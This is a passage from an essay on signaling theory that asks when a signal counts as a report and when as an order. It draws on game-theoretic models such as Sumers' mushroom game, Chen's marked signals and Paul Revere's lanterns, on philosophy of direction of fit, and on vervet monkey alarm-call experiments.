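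This is good evidence that people change how they give advice depending on how independently the listener will have to act. But I don't think it shows that independence favors reports over orders as such, because the comparison so far is mostly between specific and general advice. Each instruction in the game covers one kind of mushroom, while each description covers a feature that three kinds share. "Pick green ones whenever you can" is an order, and it would help the picker about as much in future patches as the fact about green. Sumers and colleagues mention instructions at other levels of abstraction as a topic for future work.

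The guide in the model cares only about the picker's rewards, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If a patch has one spotted mushroom, the noisy picker takes it about 91% of the time when told that spots are worth +1, and over 99% of the time when told that they are worth +2. Participants still regularly chose the true value. They seem to have treated descriptions as reports that ought to be accurate, not just as a way to steer the tourists.

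An instruction can also serve as evidence. Sumers and colleagues modeled a "pragmatic" picker that infers what values would have led the guide to choose a given utterance, and that treats an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking mainly of the present patch. A literal picker simply follows "pick the red spotted one", while the pragmatic picker also learns something from it about what mushrooms are worth. Using the participants' own utterances, the pragmatic picker averaged 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for the literal one, and most of the improvement came from instructions.

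The model's mathematics is the same whether the values represent which mushrooms are poisonous or which ones the guide likes. *How to talk so AI will learn* uses the mushroom story to study how people might communicate their preferences to machines, so it relies on treating a goal as a state.

Later work has varied who knows what. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), the teacher's utterance depends only on the values, and only the student uses the objects at hand, as in the two-box game. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a learner combine demonstrations with ambiguous instructions to infer what a user wants. Clarifying the instructions beforehand improved its performance on preferences absent from its training. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) uses a language model to turn a user's stated preference into a reward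 function. The function can score either whole subtasks or low-level actions, the same choice we faced between opening a box and moving a hand.

### What an order reveals about the sender

A sender may leave a choice to the receiver for more than one reason. *Position* (2026) distinguishes a speaker who doesn't care which option the listener takes from one who cares but trusts the listener to choose well. Suzuki (2017), in *Directives, expressives, and motivation*, shows how trust could lead a supervisor to withhold guidance even when she and the agent agree on what a good result is.

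The supervisor knows which method suits the current task, but the agent might not. The supervisor's trust, p, is the probability she assigns to his knowing. He chooses a method and how hard to work, and he finds work less unpleasant the more he thinks she trusts him. In Suzuki's main example, there are ten equally likely states, each with its own right method, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With effort e, the right method produces 2e and a wrong one produces nothing. A safe method produces a fraction λ of what the right one would. The agent's cost of effort is e²/2 − pe, so with the right method, his best choice of e is 2 plus his expected value of p.

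In one equilibrium, the supervisor always names the method. This reveals nothing about her trust, so the agent's effort is 2.5 and his output is 5. In another, she names the method only if p is below some cutoff, and otherwise says something like "I trust you". When λ is 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.81. An agent who receives a directive infers that she doesn't trust him much, and produces 4.81. A competent agent who hears "I trust you" produces 5.81, but an incompetent one falls back on the safe method and produces only 0.52. The message is believable because a supervisor who doubted the agent would not take that risk.

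Suzuki states that in this example, before the supervisor knows her own level of trust, she does better on average in the second equilibrium. This appears to be a mistake. Effort rises in proportion to believed trust, and the agent's beliefs average 0.5 in both equilibria, so the extra effort from trusted agents only offsets the lost effort from directed ones. The incompetent agents' safe choices are a net loss, so the average output is about 4.91 instead of 5. A supervisor whose trust is above about 0.85 still prefers the second equilibrium.

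Suzuki also argues that always naming the method is an unstable convention. A supervisor with high trust could break it by saying she has no suggestion because she trusts the agent, and he would have reason to believe her. Letting her first ask whether he knows the method doesn't solve the problem, because the question can reveal distrust.

The "directives" in this model are messages that identify the state, so "use method 3" and "this task calls for method 3" are the same message. The model explains why a supervisor might say nothing useful, but not why she would give an order instead of a report.

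### Private vocabularies

Players can also be unsure which signals the other can use or understand. Blume and Board's *Language Barriers* (2009) defines a message's indicative meaning as the set of states in which senders use it, and its imperative meaning as the act it leads to. Uncertainty about the sender's vocabulary disturbs the indicative meaning, and uncertainty about the receiver's disturbs the imperative meaning.

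In their first example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and both players want the receiver to choose a number as close to it as possible. The sender can always stay silent and may also have one word. If the chance that she has the word is 1/2, she uses it for states above 0.62. Silence then means either that the state is below 0.62 or that she didn't have the word. The receiver would choose 0.31 if he knew the state was below 0.62 and 0.5 if he knew she didn't have the word, so he compromises on 0.43.

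In another example with three words, the receiver may be unable to tell the second from the third. If the receiver almost certainly can't tell them apart, the sender uses the second word for states between 1/2 and 3/4. On receiving it, a receiver who can tell them apart chooses 5/8, and one who can't chooses 3/4.

Silence in the first case leads to a single act but leaves open what the sender knew, so it looks a little like an order. The second word in the other case corresponds to a definite range of states but leads to either of two acts, so it looks more like a report. Blume and Board don't classify the signals this way, and every message in their games has some meaning of each kind. They show that the two kinds of meaning can become imprecise independently, even when the players want the same thing.

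### Who should know what

If the sender knows the goal and sees the two boxes, while the receiver has neither piece of information, the sender should say "left" or "right". If instead the receiver knows the goal and the sender sees the boxes, the sender should say where the red one is. This second case resembles the arrangement in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), in which a speaker who knows the facts changes a listener's beliefs so that the listener can better achieve his own goals.

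| Who knows the goal | Who sees the boxes | Useful signal | Bits about goal | Bits about positions | Bits about movement | Bits about box opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sender | receiver | "red" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sender | sender | "left" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| receiver | sender | "red is on the left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The signal in the last row is a report of the positions whether we count movements or outcomes as acts. "Left" is an order if movements are the acts, whether or not goals count as states. Only "red" switches between being a report and being an order depending on whether we count goals as states.

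If both players can see the boxes, the sender can use either "red" or "left", and the better choice depends on who sees more clearly. If the sender gets the positions right 90% of the time and the receiver 99%, "red" succeeds 99% of the time and "left" 90%. With the numbers reversed, "left" is better. A sender who won't be there when the boxes next move should also prefer "red", for the same reason that Sumers and colleagues' guide prefers general advice.

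These recommendations assume that the players want the same thing. Suppose the receiver still gets 1 for opening the box the sender wants, but gets an extra 2 for opening the red box. A receiver who sees the boxes will open the red one even after hearing "blue". A receiver who can't see them and hears "left" can't tell which box is red, so he can do no better than obey.

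## How languages mark the difference

If the sender in the two-box game spoke in full sentences, the receiver could usually tell a report from an order by its grammar. "The food is in the red box" is phrased as a report and "Open the red box" as an order, no matter who knows the goal or who sees the boxes. Some writers think models of signaling should start from this difference in form, or from the different effects the two kinds of sentence have on a conversation.

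### Mood and force

Mood is the grammatical property of a clause that distinguishes "The door is closed" from "Close the door". Force is what a speaker does with a sentence on a particular occasion, such as asserting, asking, ordering or warning.

Roberts (2018), in *Speech Acts in Discourse Context*, cites evidence that all known languages have three basic clause types, each with a default use. Speakers use declaratives like "The door is closed" to make assertions, interrogatives to ask questions, and imperatives to propose that the person addressed adopt a goal. Languages mark these types with word order, word endings, special words and other devices. According to Chen, many languages, though not all, have markers on the verb or elsewhere that are used only in imperatives.

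The defaults can fail. Someone carrying two suitcases who says "The door is closed" is probably asking you to open it. Someone who says "Get well soon" isn't giving you an order, since you can't get well at will. One test for mood is whether a listener can sensibly reply "That's not true". The reply makes sense after "The door is closed", even when the speaker is hinting at a request, but not after "Close the door".

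In people's messages to AI systems, grammatical mood often doesn't match force. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) counts a prompt as a directive if it asks the system for something, whatever its grammar. Imperatives made up 34.1% of directives in the 2023 sample and 28.0% in the 2025 sample. About a third in each year were questions seeking information. A few prompts combined a question with an imperative, such as "Does measurement require two? Answer in one word." Others were fragments, such as "to English", which requests a translation just as a full imperative would. Counting only imperatives would therefore miss most of the directives in these samples.

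### Franke's two models

A signaling game that incorporates the linguists' distinction has to model form, force, or both. Franke, who objected to Lewis's criterion on linguistic grounds, offers two simple models in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*. One separates assertions from imperatives by what they denote, and the other by their pragmatic effect on the people in the conversation.

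A sentence's denotation is the part of its meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. On one influential theory, a declarative denotes a proposition, which can be true or false, while an imperative denotes a property the person addressed is supposed to acquire, such as being someone who closes the door. The nearest equivalents in a signaling game are sets of states and sets of acts, which Blume and Board call a signal's indicative and imperative meanings. In *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Franke credits Lewis with this pairing.

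These sets can look quite different. In one of Franke's examples, six equally likely states are ordered, like heights, and each has a matching act. Both players get 5 for a perfect match, minus 1 for each step by which the receiver misses. With only two signals, the sender can use one for the three lowest states, and the receiver can respond with the act that matches the middle one. The signal's indicative meaning is then three states, and its imperative meaning is a single act. The signal still has both kinds of meaning, so if denotation is to separate assertions from imperatives, something else about the signal must determine which meaning counts.

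Pragmatic effect is a more promising way to distinguish indicatives from imperatives. A common model of conversation includes a record of what everyone takes for granted and a to-do list for each person. A speaker who says "The door is closed" proposes an addition to the shared record, while one who says "Close the door" proposes an addition to the listener's list. An ordinary signaling game has no such list. A receiver who doesn't respond as expected gets a low payoff but hasn't failed to do anything he was supposed to do. Franke argues that modeling the act of giving a directive requires a mechanism by which meanings and norms evolve together.

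We can see what a norm might add by returning to Revere. (This illustration is much simpler than a model in which norms evolve.) Revere gets 1 for raising the right defense and 0 for the wrong one. One lantern is hanging, which normally goes with a land attack, but he thinks he can see ships. Taking everything into account, he believes with probability q that the British are coming by sea. Now suppose the town fines anyone who sees one lantern and doesn't raise the land defense, and that the fine costs f whichever way the British come. Revere expects q − f from the sea defense and 1 − q from the land defense, so he departs from the code only if

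q > (1 + f)/2

With no fine, he departs from it when he thinks a sea attack is the more likely of the two, but with a fine of 0.5, he has to be more than 75% sure of one.

The town could instead fine the sexton whenever he hangs one lantern and the British don't come by land, whatever Revere does. Revere's threshold would then stay at 50%, but the sexton would have a reason to check the route more carefully. The code and the events of an ordinary night are the same in both towns. The towns differ in whom they hold responsible for what, and we can describe the fines without using the words "report" or "order".

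This gives us something to observe that the basic game lacked, but the example simply assumes the fines. A full explanation would need to include a reason for the town to want Revere to follow a lantern he thinks is probably wrong. That might make sense if scouts tend to be overconfident, or if the militia would do worse by splitting up than by all raising the wrong defense.

### Chen's two-part signals

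Norms are one way to bring in the linguists' distinction, but Chen approaches it through form. Chen wants a model with two features of natural language. The first is a marker, a part of the signal that shows whether the whole is indicative or imperative. The second is common content, which means that some pair of signals should be about the same state of affairs and differ only in mood, as the two sentences about the door do. Huttegger's and Zollman's signals have no parts, so they can't contain a marker.

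Chen's Marked Signaling Game has one sender and one receiver. The state has three components, each with two equally likely values. The sender sees two components and sends a signal with two parts, n1 or n2 followed by m1 or m2. The receiver sees the signal and the third component, then chooses between two acts.

Chen presents the game mostly in symbols, but a story about boxes fits his payoffs. Suppose there are two pairs of boxes, each with a red box and a blue one. In the fixed pair, the red box is always on the left. In the movable pair, either box can be on the left. Food is in one of the four boxes. The sender knows which pair it is in and the color of the box, while the receiver can see only how the movable pair stands. The receiver can pull a left lever, which opens the left box of each pair, or a right lever, which opens the right boxes. Both players get 1 if the receiver opens the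 box with the food and 0 otherwise. The table shows which lever earns the payoff in each of the eight states:

| What the sender sees | Movable pair has red on the left | Movable pair has blue on the left |
|---|---|---|
| fixed pair, red | left | left |
| fixed pair, blue | right | right |
| movable pair, red | left | right |
| movable pair, blue | right | left |

In one successful code, n1 goes with the fixed pair, n2 with the movable pair, m1 with red and m2 with blue. When the receiver gets n1 and m1, he can pull the left lever without looking at anything. When he gets n2 and m1, he knows the food is in a red box but has to check where that box is. Chen therefore treats n1 as an imperative marker, since it shows that the message alone determines the act, and n2 as an indicative marker, since it shows that the receiver must also consult something else. m1 supplies the content common to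 both messages.

The marker helps the receiver always succeed. If he saw only m1, he could do no better than pull the left lever, which would succeed three times in four. The marker also tracks half of the asymmetry that Zollman wanted. A message containing n1 carries 1 bit about which lever the receiver will pull, and a message containing n2 carries none, although both identify everything the sender saw.

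### Why only a third of the codes work this way

The sender can see four combinations, and each requires a different pattern of responses, so each needs its own message. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four messages, and each gives a strict Nash equilibrium in which the players always succeed. In 8 of these, each part of the signal tracks one component of the state. Chen calls the other 16 "cross-cutting" because at least one part doesn't correspond to any single component. For example, the players might keep n1 and n2 as before but use m1 for red in the fixed pair and blue in the movable pair.

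That code still has a mood marker, because n1 shows that the receiver needn't look. The same is true of 8 of the 16 cross-cutting codes. So 16 of the 24 successful codes mark the difference between Chen's indicatives and imperatives, but only 8 of them also have common content.

The line between those two groups of 8 depends on how we describe the state. Suppose someone repaints the movable boxes, turning the red one blue and the blue one red. The players still send the same messages and pull the same levers for food in the same places, and the payoff table doesn't change. But m1, which used to go with red in both pairs, now goes with red in one and blue in the other, so a code with common content has become a cross-cutting one. If color is a real similarity between boxes, we have a reason to prefer the first description, but the players don't, because nothing in the game rewards them for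 treating two red boxes alike.

This helps explain the results of Chen's simulations of the game with simple reinforcement learning. Among the runs that reached one of the 24 successful codes, only about a third reached one of the 8 in which each part tracks one component, which matches the share of those codes among the 24. In the urn process, a ball stands for a whole message, so adding a ball for "n1 m1" does not reinforce "n1 m2", and the learner cannot detect that the two messages share a part. If a new sound replaced m1, the players would have to learn both messages containing it from scratch, whereas an English speaker who learned a new word for "door" could use it at once in statements and commands.

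Chen's simulations therefore show that a marker with common content can arise without anyone planning it, but not why so many languages have one. Explaining that would probably require a model with learners that generalize from one message to another, or with more states than players could learn one at a time.

### What the marker means

Chen raises an objection to his own reading. Since n1 tracks one component of the state, it may only report that component. In the story, n1 would then mean "the food is in the fixed pair", and the whole message would be an ordinary two-part report. Chen accepts this interpretation as legitimate and claims only that his own is also plausible.

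The criterion in Franke's later paper supports the objection. Under it, a signal means a state if senders use it in that state, this use evolved because of how receivers respond, and that response evolved because senders use the signal in that state. Franke admits that he has no precise account of what "evolved because" means, but n1 plausibly meets the criterion. Senders use n1 for the fixed pair because receivers then stop relying on how the movable boxes stand, and receivers respond this way because senders use n1 for the fixed pair.

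Chen suggests weakening the objection by having the receiver first decide whether to look at the third component. Suppose looking lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. After n1 he gets 1 if he doesn't look and 0.9 if he does. After n2 he gets 0.9 if he looks and only 0.5 on average if he doesn't. The marker now affects whether he looks before pulling a lever, which makes it seem more like an instruction about how to treat the rest of the message.

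But the repair also recreates the basic game, with two conditions (fixed pair and movable pair), two responses (looking and not looking), and one best response to each condition. So although the repair gives the marker a use, n1 can mean either "the food is in the fixed pair" or "don't bother to look". Like Lewis's signals, it is neutral between reporting and directing.

The common content in the game also differs from that of the door sentences. Chen describes "The door is closed" as saying that a state of affairs obtains, and "Close the door" as directing someone to bring it about. In his game, the sender uses m1, with either marker, only when the food is already in a red box, and the receiver cannot put the food there. A closer match for "Close the door" would be a signal that the sender uses when the door is open and that leads the receiver to close it.

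### How the practices could have evolved

Chen's game starts with a sender who always wants the receiver to succeed, but people often have reasons to mislead each other or ignore each other's wishes. Assertions and commands may therefore need social support as well as a grammatical marker. In *The cultural evolution of speech act norms*, Green (2025) sketches how the modern practice of making assertions could have developed through cultural evolution, in which customs change and spread as people learn from each other. He then gives a shorter, similar account of imperatives.

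In *Assertion and Convention*, Green describes types of speech act as institutions that help people achieve social aims such as permitting, forbidding, changing who has power over whom, or passing on information. He suggests that cultural evolution has shaped assertion to help people transmit information reliably. We should therefore expect norms about when to assert something, though not necessarily precise ones. Asserting something also commits the speaker, and *On the Genealogy and Potential Abuse of Assertoric Norms* (Green 2023) argues that this commitment has several dimensions. An earlier practice could have had some of them without the others. For instance, people might have lost credibility for saying false things before anyone expected them to give evidence on request.

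Green concludes that if his reconstructions are plausible, asserting and directing are adaptive in the communities that practice them, and so are not arbitrary. He presents this as a problem for conventionalists, who hold that speech acts depend on conventions that could have been otherwise. But a practice can be both adaptive and arbitrary. A code in which one lantern means a land attack is much better than no code, but the opposite code would have worked just as well. To show that a practice isn't arbitrary, Green also needs to show that no alternative would have worked equally well.

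That claim is more plausible for the practice of holding speakers responsible for what they say than for the way a language marks assertions. In Chen's game, having some way to show whether the receiver must look raises the success rate from 75% to 100%, but n1 and n2 could swap roles without lowering it. Similarly, a community may need some way to hold speakers responsible, but it hardly matters whether its language marks assertions by word order or by a verb ending.

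Commands are harder to explain in this way. A norm against false assertion restricts the speaker but makes people more willing to believe her, whereas a norm of obedience restricts the listener and may give him nothing in return. If the militia has to act together, everyone in it can gain from following a single commander, even one who is sometimes wrong. If the commander's interests differ from theirs, obedience may last because he can punish people who disobey, and it can then benefit him without benefiting them.

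## Direction of fit, and where the criteria disagree

In a community with a norm of obedience, when an order and an act don't match, the person who received the order should have acted differently. Philosophers call this kind of fact direction of fit, and many use it to define the difference between describing and directing. If the signals in Lewis's game had a direction of fit, we could use it to tell reports from orders.

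### The shopper and the detective

The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). In section 32, a man goes round a town with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But suppose they both say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The shopper has bought the wrong thing and should go back for butter, whereas the detective has written the wrong thing and should correct his record. It would be absurd for the shopper to fix his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his wife's list.

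In the 1970s, John Searle used this contrast to classify speech acts. The words of an assertion should fit the world, whereas an order or request is meant to make the world fit the words. Thanks and apologies have no direction of fit. A declaration such as "The meeting is adjourned" has both directions, because saying it in the right circumstances makes it true.

Searle gave promises the same direction of fit as orders, although the speaker has to keep a promise. So even if the world should change to fit a signal, the signal may not be an order. If the sexton commanded his own troops, one lantern could be his promise to hold the land route, which Revere could rely on when making his plans.

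### Describing fit or prescribing it

On the dispositional reading, which the philosopher Michael Smith defended, direction of fit depends on how a state of mind responds to contrary evidence. If you believe there is butter in the fridge and also want there to be, then when you look and see none, you tend to lose the belief but keep the desire, and may go to the shop. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) finds a circularity in Smith's version. The belief is removed by a perception-like state that there is no butter, and if that state works like a belief, the account uses belief to explain what belief is.

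We can apply the dispositional reading to signals too, because we can observe when a signal stops, but it doesn't separate reports from orders. For example, a car's seat belt chime sounds for as long as the driver's belt is undone. If the chime means "your belt is undone", it behaves like a belief, because it stops as soon as that is false. If it means "fasten your belt", it behaves like a desire, because it continues until the driver fastens the belt. The disposition is the same in both cases, so we can't say which direction of fit the chime has until we have decided what it means.

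On the normative reading, a person ought to give up a false belief, whether or not they do, but need not give up an unsatisfied desire. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) objects to Smith's analysis and to Lloyd Humberstone's, which relies on higher-order mental states, and then defends a normative account.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, challenge the metaphor on both readings. Exceptions to the dispositional reading are easy to find. A mother may go on believing that her son is innocent despite the evidence, and a runner may stop wanting to win once she sees that she is last. The normative reading allows for such people, since it concerns only what they ought to do. But it has to explain why the mother should give up her state of mind while the runner could have kept hers. The obvious answer is that one is a belief and the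 other a desire, which is the distinction direction of fit was meant to explain.

Kim Frost argued in 2014 that no theory of direction of fit is correct. These theories treat the two directions as one relation with its terms reversed, so that either the mind ought to fit the world or the world ought to fit the mind. Frost denies that any such relation exists. The objection has some force, because if you want rain and the sky stays clear, you haven't made a mistake, and it isn't true that the weather ought to have been different.

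### Are assertions a kind of order?

Bertrand Russell suggested in 1940 that every statement by an adult is really an imperative with an implicit "know that" in front of it. Schiller's *Directing Thought* (2025) defends a modified version of this view, in which whatever makes an act an assertion also makes it a directive.

Schiller starts from the view that a speech act's type depends on what the speaker intends. To direct someone is to intend that they do something for practical reasons, that is, because it serves some aim of theirs. Schiller adopts Robert Stalnaker's view that to assert something is to intend that the listener accept it for the purposes of the conversation. We can have practical reasons for accepting what we don't believe. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man is drinking Perrier, but goes along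 with the description because correcting it would only interrupt the conversation. If accepting something is a practical response, and to assert something is to intend that the listener accept it, then assertions are directives.

The argument depends on speakers aiming for acceptance rather than belief. Paul Grice thought that speakers aim to produce beliefs, which should depend on evidence, and Schiller agrees that the thesis would be false on that view. In one of Schiller's examples, you say that you are hungry, and someone who doubts it makes you a sandwich anyway. Schiller counts your assertion as a success. This is plausible if you only wanted the sandwich, but a defendant who tells the jury that he was at home wants them to believe it, not just act as if it were true.

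Even if Schiller is right, Anscombe's two lists still differ. Suppose the detective's record is an instruction to his client to accept that the shopper bought butter. If the basket contains margarine, a client who follows the instruction has done nothing wrong, but the detective still has to correct the record. Schiller doesn't deny that asserting something is meaningfully different from directing someone to act. We would still need that distinction to separate orders to accept something from other orders.

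### Whose rule is at fault?

Anscombe compares the shopper's list and the detective's list with the same basket. In the basic signaling game, we compare the signal with both a state that comes before it and an act that comes after it. The order of moves determines the direction of fit in each comparison. Nobody in the game can change the state, so if the signal and state don't match, the signal is wrong. The sender can't revise the signal once the receiver has acted, so if the signal and act don't match, the act should have been different.

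Harms's primitive content has both directions of fit. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* explains that this content depends on a tracking convention, which specifies the state that makes a signal true, and a consequence convention, which specifies the proper response. Sending m1 in s2 breaks the tracking convention, and answering m1 with a2 breaks the consequence convention. So m1 should fit the state and the act should fit m1, which again makes the signal both a report and an order.

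To get further, we would need a fact about whose rule is at fault when the act doesn't suit the state, and the shared payoff doesn't supply one. Suppose the sexton follows the straight code and Revere the crossed one, so that they fail every time. If either man alone changes his rule, their shared payoff rises from 0 to 1. That payoff, u(s, a), depends only on the state and the act, not on the signal. We can tell from the payoff that the two rules don't fit together, but not which man should have used a different one.

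If ten other riders already use the straight code with the sexton, it makes more sense for Revere to change than for the sexton to. But this still doesn't tell us whether Revere has been misunderstanding reports or misreading orders. The two readings assign blame differently only if the act can be wrong for the state even when both players follow their code. This never happens in a signaling system of the basic game, but it does when there are more states than signals.

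### One game, scored by every criterion

Shea and colleagues discuss a game of this kind, adapted from Skyrms, with three equally likely states, three acts and only two signals. They present it in symbols, but the lanterns fit it well if we let the British also come by river. Each attack has its own best defense, and both men get the same payoff:

| State | a1: land defense | a2: river defense | a3: sea defense |
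|---|---|---|---|
| s1: attack by land | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| s2: attack by river | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| s3: attack by sea | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sexton hangs one lantern (m1) for land or river and two (m2) for sea. Revere answers one lantern with the land defense and two with the sea defense, and never uses the river defense. Their average payoff is (7 + 4 + 10)/3 = 7, the highest possible with two signals, and either man would lower it by changing his rule alone. But on river nights the act doesn't suit the state, even though both men follow the code, because the land defense earns 4 and the river defense would have earned 6.

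By Zollman's criterion, one lantern is an order, because it determines the defense but leaves two possible routes. Two lanterns determine both the route and the defense, so they are neither an order nor a report. Together, the signals remove 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the route, or 58%, and all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the defense. Because the number of bits removed is the same for the route and the defense, Martínez and Barlassina's Informational Asymmetry Principle gives the signals both kinds of content. Judging by shares instead, we might call the code mostly imperative, much as *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* describes pain.

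Lewis's criterion doesn't determine whether the signals are indicative or imperative, because the game doesn't specify who deliberates. The sexton groups the routes for Revere, but this doesn't show that he deliberates. He may group land and river only because he has no third signal, and would leave the choice to Revere if he had one. Franke's linguistic criteria don't apply, because lantern signals have no grammar.

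Skyrms's vectors give one lantern both indicative and imperative content, with the same numbers as in his own game with three states and two signals. Its indicative content is "land or river", which is true every time, and its imperative content singles out the land defense. Birch's account gives no answer, because it requires an equilibrium with a different signal for each state, and two signals aren't enough for that.

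Without signals, always using the land defense or always using the river defense would average 3.67, and always using the sea defense would average 4, so the baseline for functional content is 4. One lantern leads to a payoff of 7 on land nights, which is above the baseline, and 4 on river nights, which only equals it. Shea and colleagues therefore give one lantern the functional content (1, 0, 0), or "by land".

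One lantern is therefore false on every river night, which is half the times the sexton uses it. This is another exception to Shea and colleagues' claim that the deception case is their first with a false signal. Two lanterns mean "by sea", so they would also be false on a river night. The sexton can't send a true signal on those nights, and the best he can do for Revere is to send the more useful of the two false ones.

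| Criterion | One lantern | Two lanterns | Is one lantern false on river nights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| who deliberates (Lewis) | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| perfect information about one side only (Zollman) | order | neither | not part of the test |
| bits compared (Martínez and Barlassina) | both | both | not part of the test |
| probability vectors (Skyrms) | both | both | no |
| nearest separating equilibrium (Birch) | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
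| functional content | "by land" | "by sea" | yes |
| grammatical form (Franke) | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| direction of fit, from the order of moves | both | both | depends on the content we assign |

The entries for functional content concern only states, so "by land" doesn't mean that one lantern is a pure report.

### What would change the verdicts

Some of these disagreements come from how we divide up the states. If we merged land and river into one state, "not by sea", one lantern would determine the state as well as the act, and it would no longer be an order by Zollman's criterion. There was a strong case for merging states when the same defense was best against several routes. The case is weaker here, because Revere would use different defenses against land and river attacks if he could tell them apart. Knowing the exact route would raise the average payoff from 7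 to 7.67. So if we count the states that the receiver would benefit from distinguishing, there are three, and this is a better example of an order than the one with eight routes.

Whether a signal counts as an order or a report also depends on whether we consider other receivers. Suppose a second rider commands the reserves and sends them to whichever side Revere leaves open, so he answers one lantern with the sea defense and two with the land defense. If we pick one of the two riders at random, one lantern no longer carries any information about what that rider will do, though it still carries 0.58 bits about the route. It stops being an order by Zollman's criterion, and it becomes a report if we compare the bits it carries about the act and the route. Revere's signals, acts and payoffs can stay the same, so, as with the two captains, the result is acceptable only if content belongs to the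 whole code.

Changing the payoffs doesn't affect Skyrms's vectors or Zollman's criterion as long as the players keep the same rules, but it can change functional content. If a successful sea defense earned 9 instead of 10, the baseline would fall from 4 to 3.67. The land defense would then beat the baseline on river nights, and the functional content of one lantern would become (0.91, 0.09, 0), or "land or river". One lantern is false half the time under the original payoffs but would always be true under the new ones, even though the only changed payoff is one the players receive when two lanterns are hanging.

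This sensitivity is a serious problem for the verdict that one lantern means "by land". Without signals, Revere would always use the sea defense, earning 2 on land nights, 0 on river nights and 10 on sea nights. The lanterns raise these payoffs to 7, 4 and 10. River nights therefore provide 4 of the 9 points gained, so the sexton has good reason to keep using one lantern for river attacks. A measure of what keeps the signal in use should presumably give those nights some weight. Comparing payoffs within each state fails here, as in the basic game, because it would leave the two-lantern signal with no content.

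The remaining dispute is about whether a signal must be able to be false or disobeyed before we can call it a report or an order. Isaac doesn't require this. Birch, like Shea and colleagues, wants a theory to allow for false reports, and it would similarly have to allow for disobeyed orders. In this game, a signal can lead the receiver to the wrong act for the state without anyone lying, disobeying or making a mistake. If we treat every such failure as a false report, we will find falsehoods wherever there are too few signals.

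Schiller's view suggests another way to describe the river nights. "The British are coming by land" is false on those nights, but "act as though they are coming by land" is good advice, because following it earns 4 and the only other signal would lead to 0. Revere can accept it the way Bob accepts the martini, without anyone having to believe it. "Act as though it is s1" and "do a1" are equivalent in the basic game, and they are equivalent here too because the land defense is the best response to a land attack. On this reading, one lantern is an order, as it is by Zollman's criterion, and its connection with land attacks explains which act it prescribes.

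## Animal alarm, begging and request signals

Researchers who study animal signals have to discover the states, acts and payoffs, which we can simply stipulate in the lantern example. They record what was happening when an animal signaled, which links the signal to a state, and what other animals did next, which links it to an act. Some biologists call the mutual information between signal and state "broadcast information" and that between signal and act "transmitted information". But Stegmann (2018) points out in *The Content of Animal Signals* that biologists don't normally take a signal to be about its effects on receivers. They tend to assume at the outset that animal signals are reports.

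### The vervet playbacks

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980), Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested whether the calls alone would make other monkeys respond. They hid a loudspeaker near monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, and played recorded alarms when no predator was around. They ran 88 trials, filming for 10 seconds before and after each call. They also varied the length and loudness of the calls, in case the monkeys were responding only to how agitated the caller sounded.

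The table shows in how many trials at least one monkey showed each response for longer after the call than before it:

| Call | Monkeys' location | Trials | Ran into a tree, or higher up | Ran into cover, or out of the tree | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | ground | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| eagle | ground | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| snake | ground | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
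| leopard | tree | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| eagle | tree | 17 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| snake | tree | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

As textbooks describe, vervets' responses typically differed by call, with the leopard call sending them up trees, the eagle call making them look up or run into bushes, and the snake call making them look down. However, in 11 of the 19 leopard-call trials with monkeys on the ground, none ran into a tree.

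In a playback experiment, researchers choose the signal while the state stays fixed, so we can estimate Calcott and colleagues' measure of average control from the results. If the three calls are equally common, the choice of call has about 0.28 bits of control over whether any monkey on the ground looks down, and about 0.08 bits over whether any runs into a tree. These are rough estimates from small samples.

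The calls seem to carry much more information about predators. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) used a statistical classifier to sort 235 alarm calls from 24 females by sound, and it matched 98.7% of them to the right kind of predator. If the three kinds are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, the calls carry about 1.47 of a possible 1.58 bits about the kind of predator. By Martínez and Barlassina's principle, the calls would be reports.

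However, the comparison isn't fair. Whether a monkey runs into a tree is a yes-or-no question, so a call can carry at most 1 bit about it. A more detailed record of what the monkeys did might raise the figure. The figure for predators also depends on which situations we include. When Price and colleagues added similar-sounding calls that females gave during fights, the classifier's success rate fell to 71.4%.

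The monkeys' responses also varied with their location. The eagle call sent some monkeys on the ground into bushes and some monkeys in trees out of them. As with Zollman's two captains, different responses to the same call favor reading the call as a report, while the same response in every context would favor reading it as an order. The snake call came closest to a fixed response, since monkeys looked down in 14 of 19 trials on the ground and in all 9 in trees. By this test it resembles the order "look down", although Huttegger read it as a report.

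These results don't settle which reading is right. We could count running into a bush and running out of a tree as one act, "get out of an eagle's reach", and the eagle call would then look more like an order too. Also, 10 seconds of film can't show whether a monkey is deciding what to do, so the playbacks can't test Lewis's criterion directly.

### Functional reference and its critics

In 1993, Joseph Macedonia and Christopher Evans proposed two criteria for calling an animal signal "functionally referential", meaning that it works as though it referred to something in the world. The production criterion is that only a particular kind of stimulus elicits the signal. The perception criterion is that the signal produces the same response as the stimulus would, even without contextual cues. Neither criterion requires assumptions about what the caller has in mind.

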